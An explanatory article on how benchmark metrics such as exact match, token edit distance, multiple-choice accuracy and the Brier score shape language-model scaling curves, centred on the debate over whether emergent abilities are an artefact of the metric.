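# Continuous evaluation metrics for language models, and how the choice of metric changes scaling curves

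## How a model's answers become a benchmark score

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. A metric is the rule that turns a model's output into a score, and the same output can get very different scores under different metrics. Researchers often plot scores against the size of the models or the amount of computation used to train them, and call the plot a scaling curve. On some curves an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of this apparent suddenness comes from the metric.

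### From tokens to loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. A token covers about 0.7 of a word on average for GPT-3, the model family that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

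The same calculation gives the probability of a text that the model did not write. Suppose the right answer to a question is two tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.2, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. These products become tiny for long texts, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the log-probability of this answer is (−0.69) + (−1.61) = −2.30. A log-probability of zero means the text has a probability of 1, and lower values mean the text is less likely under the model.

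Loss is the same quantity with the sign changed, averaged over the tokens of a test text, so lower is better. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss on a very large body of text.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it from the number of parameters and training tokens. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. That makes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

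A scaling curve needs several models that differ in scale and in little else. Developers therefore train families: GPT-3 comprises eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. Within such families loss falls with striking regularity. A common way to write the relation is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is training compute (or parameters, or data), *A* is a constant, *α* sets how fast the loss falls, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Take the floor away and plot what remains with both axes logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves of this kind, without the floor, to models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and with their exponent for compute, 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies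 it by about 0.89. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The law has no proof behind it, and the slope changes from one experimental set-up to another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model. Inside a single family, though, it has been good enough for developers to predict the loss of a large model from small ones.

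### Two ways of marking an answer

People usually want to know whether a model can add, translate or answer questions about law, rather than what its loss is, so they score it on tasks. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, defines the two dominant metrics. Exact match applies to text that the model generates, and gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. The other metric applies to multiple-choice questions, and gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros.

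A score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score that random guessing would earn. The chance level is 25% on four-option questions. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on five-option analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, where it is 20%. For exact match, the chance level is near zero because there are so many possible strings to guess from, but it is rarely exactly zero. In a test that adds two whole numbers below 100, answering "99" every time will be right once in a hundred.

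### What a test can and cannot resolve

The resolution of a test is the smallest difference in ability it can detect. It depends on what the metric records about each answer and on how many answers the researchers score. The two factors need different fixes when they limit resolution.

Suppose two models are asked to add 48 and 76, a sum OpenAI used as an example, and both answer 114 because they fail to carry the one. The first model gave the right answer, 124, a probability of 0.001. The second gave it 0.4, slightly less than it gave 114. Exact match scores both models 0, but their log-probabilities for the right answer are −6.9 and −0.9. A researcher who keeps only the exact-match scores loses this large difference.

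The number of questions on a test limits how small an ability the score can detect. A model that gets one problem in a thousand right will score exactly zero on a 100-problem test about nine times in ten, which makes it indistinguishable from a model with no ability. On 2,000 problems it will get two right on average, and the chance of a zero drops to about 14%. A score on a 100-question test also moves in steps of a full percentage point. Chance adds further noise. OpenAI put the standard deviation at 1.2 percentage points on a reading test with 1,500 three-way questions, where guessing earns 33%, so a model with a true accuracy of 34% would be hard to tell from a guesser. Some tasks in well-known collections are far smaller. One on logical arguments has 32 questions, so a single answer shifts the score by about three points.

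A longer test reduces the noise. It does nothing to recover the gap between 0.001 and 0.4 on the sum above.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The puzzle behind the rest of this subject first became prominent in 2020, when OpenAI tested all eight GPT-3 models on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind. Only exactly correct answers counted. The models had no special training for the task. Each prompt gave 50 solved examples and then a new problem for the model to answer, a method called few-shot prompting. The same experiments included word puzzles, such as recovering "inevitably" from "lyinevitab", which were also marked right or wrong.

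| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Two-digit addition | Cycled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5% | 27.7% |
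| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100.0% | 37.9% |

Accuracy on two-digit addition stays below 12% for the six smallest models, then rises to 55% and 100% for the next two. Three-digit accuracy rises more sharply, from about 1% at 6.7 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these gains. OpenAI searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and the models' errors often looked like failed calculations, such as forgetting to carry.

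The jump in the table may be less abrupt than it looks, because the largest model used nearly 14 times the compute of the one before it, while the earlier steps were threefold at most. The data don't show how accuracy changes between those last two models. Scores on the letter puzzle rise steadily even though its metric is just as strict, so all-or-nothing marking does not always produce a jump.

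### Emergent abilities

Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such curves in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition doesn't mention suddenness or surprise, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out, but the paper relies on both. It describes emergent abilities as ones that "would not have been directly predicted" by extending the trend of smaller models, and whose scaling curves stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above it.

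The examples came from several model families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ clearly did. On an arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3's score began to rise at 2 × 10²² operations, but the score of LaMDA, a Google family, began to rise only at 10²³. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the ability, and Wei and colleagues say that better data or training could lower it. They list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter model from Google's later PaLM family beat chance while the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not.

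The definition also leaves room for judgement about what counts as "near-random". For one large collection of tasks, two of the authors sorted the curves by hand and kept as emergent only those they confidently agreed on. Even so, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call the definition the one most used in academic work and count 137 abilities in the catalogue behind it. *Emergence* (2025) reports more than 5,500 citations for the definition, and the textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still opens with it before noting that the suddenness is disputed.

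A flat scaling curve can mislead even the people who built the model. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4%. OpenAI suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ operations), and it scored above chance.

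The safety concern is that a harmful ability, such as finding and exploiting critical software flaws, could follow the same pattern. If the usual metric stays at zero until a model already has the ability, nobody will have had time to prepare.

### The BIG-bench observation

Before Wei and colleagues published, BIG-bench had already provided evidence that the flat part of such curves hides something. Srivastava and some 450 co-authors released this collection of 204 tasks in 2022. According to a co-author's summary in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), performance generally improved gradually with scale on tasks that draw on knowledge or memory, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or with what the co-author calls brittle metrics.

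The BIG-bench authors wanted a number for "breakthrough", and their formula, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reprints, is easy to apply. List a family's scores *y* from the smallest model to the largest. For a curve that rises overall, breakthroughness is

$$B = \frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean where breakthroughness uses the median. A few huge steps raise the mean a lot but barely affect the median, so a sudden curve gets high breakthroughness and low linearity. With eight models, a perfectly even climb scores 7 on both. In the table, two-digit addition scores about 33 for breakthroughness and 4 for linearity, while the cycled letters score about 7 and 6, close to the scores for an even climb. Both measures take the models in order but ignore how much they differ in size, so they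 treat GPT-3's last step, a fourteenfold increase, like any other.

The BIG-bench paper also scored some of its breakthrough tasks with other metrics. According to Berti and colleagues, jumps on tasks such as identifying figures of speech disappeared under smoother metrics that allow partial credit. On some tasks, accuracy jumped even though the log-probability of the right answer had been improving smoothly all along.

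Wei and colleagues checked this on six BIG-bench tasks that they had classed as emergent for LaMDA. In three of them the model generates an answer (modified arithmetic, transliteration from phonetic script, unscrambling words), and in the other three it chooses among options. They reasoned beforehand that if the loss on the correct answers fell where the usual score was flat, the small models were improving in a way the score did not measure, and that if the loss was flat there too, they were not improving. The loss fell on all six tasks. On the three generative tasks, it kept falling for models of up to about 27 billion parameters, even though their error rate was close to 100%.

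The falling loss shows that the small models were improving with scale on these tasks, but it does not settle what causes the jump. On the generative tasks, the loss curve has an "elbow" at the scale where the error rate starts to drop, so a change is visible under the continuous metric too. On the multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together for much of the range and diverged only at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. Wei and colleagues could not predict that scale from the falling loss, and they still called all six abilities emergent. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence, that the metric itself creates the jumps.

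## Why exact-match scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden

Most answers run to several tokens, and exact match gives credit only when all of them are right. Suppose larger models get each token right a little more often than smaller ones do. The chance of a fully correct answer is the product of the single-token chances, which stays near zero until all of them are fairly high. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the scaling curve can therefore look abrupt even though the models improve gradually. They add that the effect is worse when a test has too few questions to distinguish a small score from zero, or when there are too few large models to show the shape of the rise.

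### All-or-nothing scoring in numbers

Let *p* be the probability that a model gets a single token right, and *L* the number of tokens in the correct answer. If *p* is the same for every token, and an error in one place makes an error elsewhere neither more nor less likely, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is close to the token edit distance, the metric that Schaeffer and colleagues used in place of exact match for arithmetic. It is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the target, so a perfect answer scores 0. The formula counts replacements only. Outputs that are too long or too short cost extra, which makes the true average a little higher. (An appendix to the paper prints *L*(1−ε), with ε as the error rate, where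 it should have *Lε*. The main text is correct.)

| *p* | Exact match, 5 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 20 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 | 81.8% | 0.2 |

If a model gets each token of a 20-token answer right with independent probability *p*, its expected exact-match score is *p*²⁰. When a model family improves from *p* = 0.5 to 0.8, its average number of errors per answer falls from ten to four, but its exact-match score rises only from about one in a million to about one in a hundred. On a 100-question test, that could easily look like no change. The later improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors per answer but raises the exact-match score from 12% to 82%.

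Token edit distance also provides more information from the same test. A hundred 20-token answers yield only 100 exact-match scores, but they contain 2,000 tokens, each of which can be right or wrong.

### How sharp a rise the formula allows

To produce a scaling curve, the formula needs a link between model size and *p*. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, *N*. The probability of a token is the exponential of minus its loss, which gives

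$$p = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{-a}\right) \qquad\qquad A = p^L = \exp\left(-L\,(N/c)^{-a}\right)$$

Here *A* is the exact-match score, *c* is a constant and *a* sets how fast the loss falls. Solving for the size that reaches a given score gives

$$N = c\left(\frac{L}{-\ln A}\right)^{1/a}$$

Answer length *L* affects the required model size only through the factor *L*<sup>1/a</sup>, which is the same for every score. Increasing the length from 5 tokens to 20 therefore multiplies the required size by 4<sup>1/a</sup>, whether the target score is 10% or 90%. On a logarithmic size axis, this shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape.

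By the paper's own formula, the curve for a long answer is no steeper than the curve for a single token, even though the paper describes sharp abilities that show up on longer sequences. The long-answer curve looks more sudden because it is shifted to the right, so its flat part covers more of the range of model sizes researchers have. Token edit distance has the same shape. Divided by *L*, it is 1 − *p*, the single-token curve turned upside down, and it starts to move at smaller sizes.

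Only *a* controls the steepness. Solving the equation at 5% and 95% shows that the rise between them takes about 58<sup>1/a</sup> times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for the loss on general text. With that value, the number of parameters would have to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude, whereas the eight GPT-3 models span about three. A loss that fell this slowly would produce no visible jump under any metric.

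The loss on the task itself therefore has to fall much faster than the loss on general text. In the formula, the two largest GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit addition, 8% and 80%, imply an *a* of about 0.93, twelve times the exponent for general text. At that rate, climbing from 5% to 95% takes a model about 80 times larger. The two exponents are compatible because, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, any one task is a tiny slice of what a model can output. Performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. Exact match explains why early progress on addition is invisible, but not why the loss on addition should fall so much faster than the loss on everything else.

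The formula also predicts the shape of the whole curve. −ln *A* should fall as a power of *N* with the same exponent everywhere, and *L* cancels out of comparisons between model sizes. GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition are far from this prediction. The implied exponent is about 0.14 between 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 1.9 between 6.7 billion and 13 billion. Sampling noise is far too small to account for the difference. Perhaps the loss on these sums began to fall faster somewhere around 10 billion parameters, or perhaps the formula describes two-digit addition poorly. Either way, exact-match scoring of a single smooth power law would not produce this change in exponent.

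### The same outputs under two metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In March 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model two solved examples, then a pair of two-digit numbers to multiply or a pair of four-digit numbers to add. They scored the same outputs under both metrics.

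Under exact match, which the paper calls accuracy, the curves for targets of four or five digits stay flat and then jump as model size increases. Under token edit distance, the same outputs improve steadily with model size. The number of errors also grows roughly in proportion to target length, consistent with the expected number, *L*(1 − *p*).

The formula also implies that the small models' true accuracies are very low rather than zero, so they then generated more test problems to check. With the extra data, all four models scored above chance on both tasks even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer. This is probably the most secure result in the paper, because it doesn't depend on changing the metric. Repeating it on harder tasks could take many more test problems, since success rates there can be far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

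The edit-distance curves are harder to interpret. They include no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap that covers the range in which GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply. A line joining those two points would look smooth whatever happened between them. The missing sizes include the 13-billion-parameter model, which had produced the abrupt step in two-digit addition. The small models were clearly improving before exact match registered it, but these four model sizes can't show whether improvement continued at a steady pace through the jump.

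### Counting the jumps in BIG-bench

For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published scores. They applied the breakthroughness formula to BIG-bench and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. (Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) gives the number of metrics as 29, but the paper has 39.) The formula only picks out candidates, so they also checked the emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the paper that defined the term, had labelled by hand. Those fell under four metrics, with over 92% under exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

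Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if emergence were a property of a model and a task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They found 92% of the jumps under two metrics, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them even if the metric had no influence. Stronger evidence is that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other metrics mostly showed no jump. The researchers also rescored some of the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps. They used the Brier score, which takes into account the probabilities behind each choice, and the jumps disappeared.

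"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the possibility that some jumps are flukes. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). With that many combinations, a few curves will look abrupt by chance.

### Making a jump on purpose

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one by changing the metric, even in models where nobody has seen a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on image models, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities.

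One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then try to rebuild it. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the same networks appeared to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly when the metric was the share of test pictures with an error below certain fixed cutoffs. Another experiment used transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Their accuracy rose gradually on single images and sharply when a point required several correct classifications in a row. A family of older image networks showed the same pattern on handwritten digits. Accuracy on a set of *L* digits is *p*<sup>L</sup> almost by construction, because the images are separate and an error on one has no effect on the next. A network that improves from 50% to 90% on single digits goes from 3% to 59% on sets of five.

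These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but they can't establish that this happened in any particular language model.

### A partly right sum is still wrong

Jason Wei (2023), in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepted much of the evidence but didn't think it mattered very much. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding the credit would be arbitrary. Researchers also work to raise whatever score a benchmark uses, so Wei thinks the score should measure the behaviour people want.

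Koyejo argued for partial credit in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). He said one can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. The article adds that for 100 + 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34.

Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, not how close two numbers are in value. If the right answer is 200, an answer of 199 scores worse than 900, because 199 has three wrong digits and 900 has only one. The number of wrong tokens also depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers, since a token may hold one digit or several. Wei's objection that the metric is arbitrary therefore has some merit, at least for arithmetic.

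The better defence of partial credit is that it can detect real changes that come before the first correct answers. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) shows the probabilities that GPT-3 models of different sizes assigned to possible answers to "What is 6 times 4?". The smallest models favoured small numbers close to 6 and 4, somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. This is only one problem, but a model that has narrowed the answer down to multiples of 4 and 6 has learned something about multiplication, and exact match gives it no credit. Measuring this progress could be very useful for predicting what the next model will do, even though the progress is of little use to someone who wants the answer.

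Wei also observed that some BIG-bench tasks rise sharply at the same model size even under metrics that award partial credit. This is weaker evidence against a simple version of the mirage argument than it first appears, because partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. BLEU, a machine translation metric, compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the output with those in a reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four results, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer identical to its reference therefore scores 0, because it contains no run of four words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a metric often used for summaries, both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

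Other critics blamed the jumps on the plots' logarithmic axis or on the gaps between model sizes. Wei redrew one of the arithmetic curves on a linear axis, and the spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters remained. A dense enough series of models might well show a smooth rise, but extending the flat part of the curve would still not predict that rise. Developers also increase model size by large multiples. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

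### Errors that depend on one another

The formula *p*<sup>L</sup> treats tokens as independent and equally hard to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

When a model samples tokens at random, the chance of producing exactly the right answer to a question is the product of that answer's token probabilities, even if the tokens are not independent. Using a single *p* for every position and every question makes this an approximation. The approximation is worse for edit distance, because after a mistake the model continues from a different text, which changes its later probabilities.

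*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) estimated how confident Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was in each digit of its answers to multiplication problems, by running it many times with random parts of the network switched off. On products of two five-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter version gave the correct first digit an average confidence of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13. One would expect the reverse, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors (592 × 392 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4), while the first digit can depend on the entire calculation. Supplying the correct earlier digits raised confidence in the last digit to 0.43, even though those digits aren't needed to calculate it. Each average covers only ten problems, but the pattern held across the lengths tested and in Mistral-7B, a model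 from another company.

GPT-3's scores also depart from the formula. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the largest model's addition accuracy as 80.4% with three-digit numbers, 25.5% with four digits and 9.3% with five. If *p* stayed at the value implied by the three-digit score, the model would get about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit ones. Longer sums evidently make each digit harder, perhaps because there are more carries to track. These scores therefore don't follow the geometric decline that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they varied the length of the target.

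The most thorough test of the formula's dependence on length uses recent models. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list, adding long numbers and moving the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They report that a formula with independent errors "does not fit the empirical data well". In their alternative, small errors build up together as the model processes a long text, and it outputs a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. If *c* is the length of the task, *r* a noise rate and *q* the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, the accuracy is

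$$A = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. With *q* = 2 this reduces to 1 − exp(−1/*rc*²), which is easier to compare with *p*<sup>L</sup>. Suppose both formulas give 50% at a length of 100. At a length of 50, independent errors give 71% and the threshold formula 94%. At a length of 1,000 they give 0.1% and 0.7%. Accuracy stays near perfect for longer, drops faster, and then tails off more slowly. The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt forced the model to follow a fixed procedure, which led Raju and Netrapalli to suspect that the model had been switching methods between short and long numbers.

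*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that in ordinary prose and reasoning, most tokens hardly matter and a few key ones decide whether an answer is right. With a 1% error rate on every token, a 1,000-token answer would be entirely right about four times in 100,000. If only 20 of the tokens could realistically go wrong, each at the same 1% rate, the answer would be right about 82% of the time.

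All of this concerns how a given model's accuracy falls as tasks get longer. The basic point about scale still holds, because a metric that requires many things to go right will hide early progress whether or not the errors are independent. But *p*<sup>L</sup> becomes less reliable for calculating actual accuracy.

### Getting from the smooth score to exact match

Suppose a model makes an average of one error per five-token answer. If the errors are independent, its exact-match score is about 33%. If one answer in five is wrong in every token and the rest are perfect, the score is 80%. If every answer contains exactly one error, the score is 0%. The average edit distance is the same in all three cases, so predicting exact match from edit distance also requires knowing how the errors are distributed across answers.

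The disagreement seems to be mainly about prediction. Wei wrote that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict exact match, but that there was no substantial evidence in 2023 that any metric could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Both complaints seem fair, because it is much easier to say afterward that a curve would have been smooth under another metric than to say beforehand where exact match will start to rise sharply.

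*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Boaz Barak, 2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who measures the height can see the athlete getting closer to clearing the hurdle.

But the hurdle is an easy case, because everyone knows to measure height. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one wrong step can make later ones wrong too. The probability of success then behaves like *p*<sup>L</sup>, where *p* is now the probability of getting a step right and L is the number of steps. Barak argues that people often don't know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts, "especially not before we solve the task". So even if we can forecast a model's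 loss precisely, we may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the training compute could not.

Barak and colleagues had earlier trained networks on parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly during training. The network's weights on the relevant inputs showed gradual progress, but finding this smooth measure required knowing which inputs were relevant.

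### What the authors claim

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between versions of their paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added a limitations section, which says that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not test several of the models with the best-known jumps, such as PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because those models were not open to outsiders. They also concede that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgement might itself have thresholds, though they knew of no research on this.

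The final version also allows for other explanations. One is that the power law behind the loss can change partway along the curve, which would fit the bend in GPT-3's two-digit addition results. Another is that models learn many separate skills, and a task that needs several of them becomes possible only when a model is large enough to have them all. Some later work also suggests that the choice of metric is not the full explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study in which abilities appeared at a certain level of loss, and the tipping point remained under continuous metrics.

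Schaeffer made stronger claims in public. He told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" and that if human-level general AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The experiments don't support such a strong claim about prediction, because the researchers rescored existing models and never used the edit distance of small models to predict the exact-match score of a larger one. The paper advises forecasters more cautiously that continuous or linear metrics are "probably better", and that anyone who prefers exact match may need a lot of test data to measure very low scores.

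## How multiple-choice accuracy loses the trend in the probabilities

Multiple-choice accuracy hides progress in a different way from exact match, because it depends on how the probability of the correct answer compares with the probabilities of the wrong ones. On a four-option question, the probabilities of three wrong answers affect the score.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step that turns the log-probability of the correct option into accuracy, and measured how closely the score tracked training compute after each one. Three of them had also written *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

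### From log-probability to accuracy

Take one question with several options. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model gives to option *i* after reading the question, and *p*<sub>c</sub> the probability of the correct option. The starting point is the log-probability, ln *p*<sub>c</sub>, and taking its exponential gives *p*<sub>c</sub>. The other scores are

$$\text{choice-normalised probability: } \hat p_c = \frac{p_c}{\sum_i p_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_i (y_i - \hat p_i)^2$$

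$$\text{accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p_c \text{ is the largest of the } \hat p_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

Converting a log-probability to a probability loses no information, because taking the logarithm reverses the conversion, but it changes which improvements look large. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds as much to the log-probability as a rise from 0.1 to 1, but adds only 0.0009 to the probability. An average of probabilities over many questions therefore mostly reflects the questions where the probability is already fairly high.

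Normalising divides the correct option's probability by the total probability of all the listed options. This discards how likely the model was to write any of them. For example, 0.02 out of a total of 0.045 gives the same score as 0.4 out of 0.9. Normalising is also the first step to use the probabilities of the wrong options, so the score can now fall because a wrong option has become more likely.

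The total probability of the answer options is often small, because the model could continue the text in many other ways. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared the probabilities of two possible next words to test whether a model believed that certain things were real. Because the two words had a low combined probability, the researchers also sampled answers and had another model sort them into "real" and "not real". Compared with the sampled answers, the normalised probabilities overstated the model's belief in fictional things.

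The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. If the correct option's normalised probability is 0.4 on a four-option question, the Brier score is 0.48 when the three wrong options have 0.2 each and 0.72 when one of them has 0.6 and the others have 0.

Accuracy depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. With four options, a normalised probability above 0.5 on the correct option guarantees a correct answer, and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 0.4 is right if the wrong options split the other 0.6 evenly, and wrong if one of them has it all.

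The same threshold can hide a decline. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment that continued training Llama 2 on text without English. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones began to deteriorate immediately, but its chosen answer changed only after about 3,000 training steps.

An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose a smaller and a larger model answer the same four-option question.

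| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Choice-normalised probability | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its log-probability improves. But the probability of one wrong option more than triples, so the total across the options rises from 0.045 to 0.10 and the correct option's share falls to 0.4. The wrong option's share is 0.5, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Its Brier score is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.5² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 0.62.

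### What the Brier score rewards

The Brier score is named after G. W. Brier, whose 1950 paper in a weather journal covered how to check probability forecasts. A perfect forecast scores 0. Uniform guessing among four options scores 0.75, because the correct option contributes (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 and each of the three wrong ones contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. A model that puts all its probability on one wrong option scores 2, so a confident error scores much worse than guessing.

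The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it really holds. To see why, let *t*<sub>i</sub> be the true chance that option *i* is correct, given what the forecaster knows. Averaging the score over the possible outcomes gives

$$\text{expected Brier score} = \Big(1 - \sum_i t_i^2\Big) + \sum_i (\hat p_i - t_i)^2$$

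The forecaster cannot change the part in brackets. The other part is zero when every reported probability matches the true chance and positive otherwise, so exaggerating never improves the expected score.

Overconfidence can raise a model's average choice-normalised probability. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to be 70% sure of one of two options. Reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.58, while claiming certainty gives 0.70. The same exaggeration worsens the Brier score from 0.42 to 0.60 and leaves accuracy at 70%. Two models can therefore rank differently under different metrics because one is overconfident, even if they know the same things.

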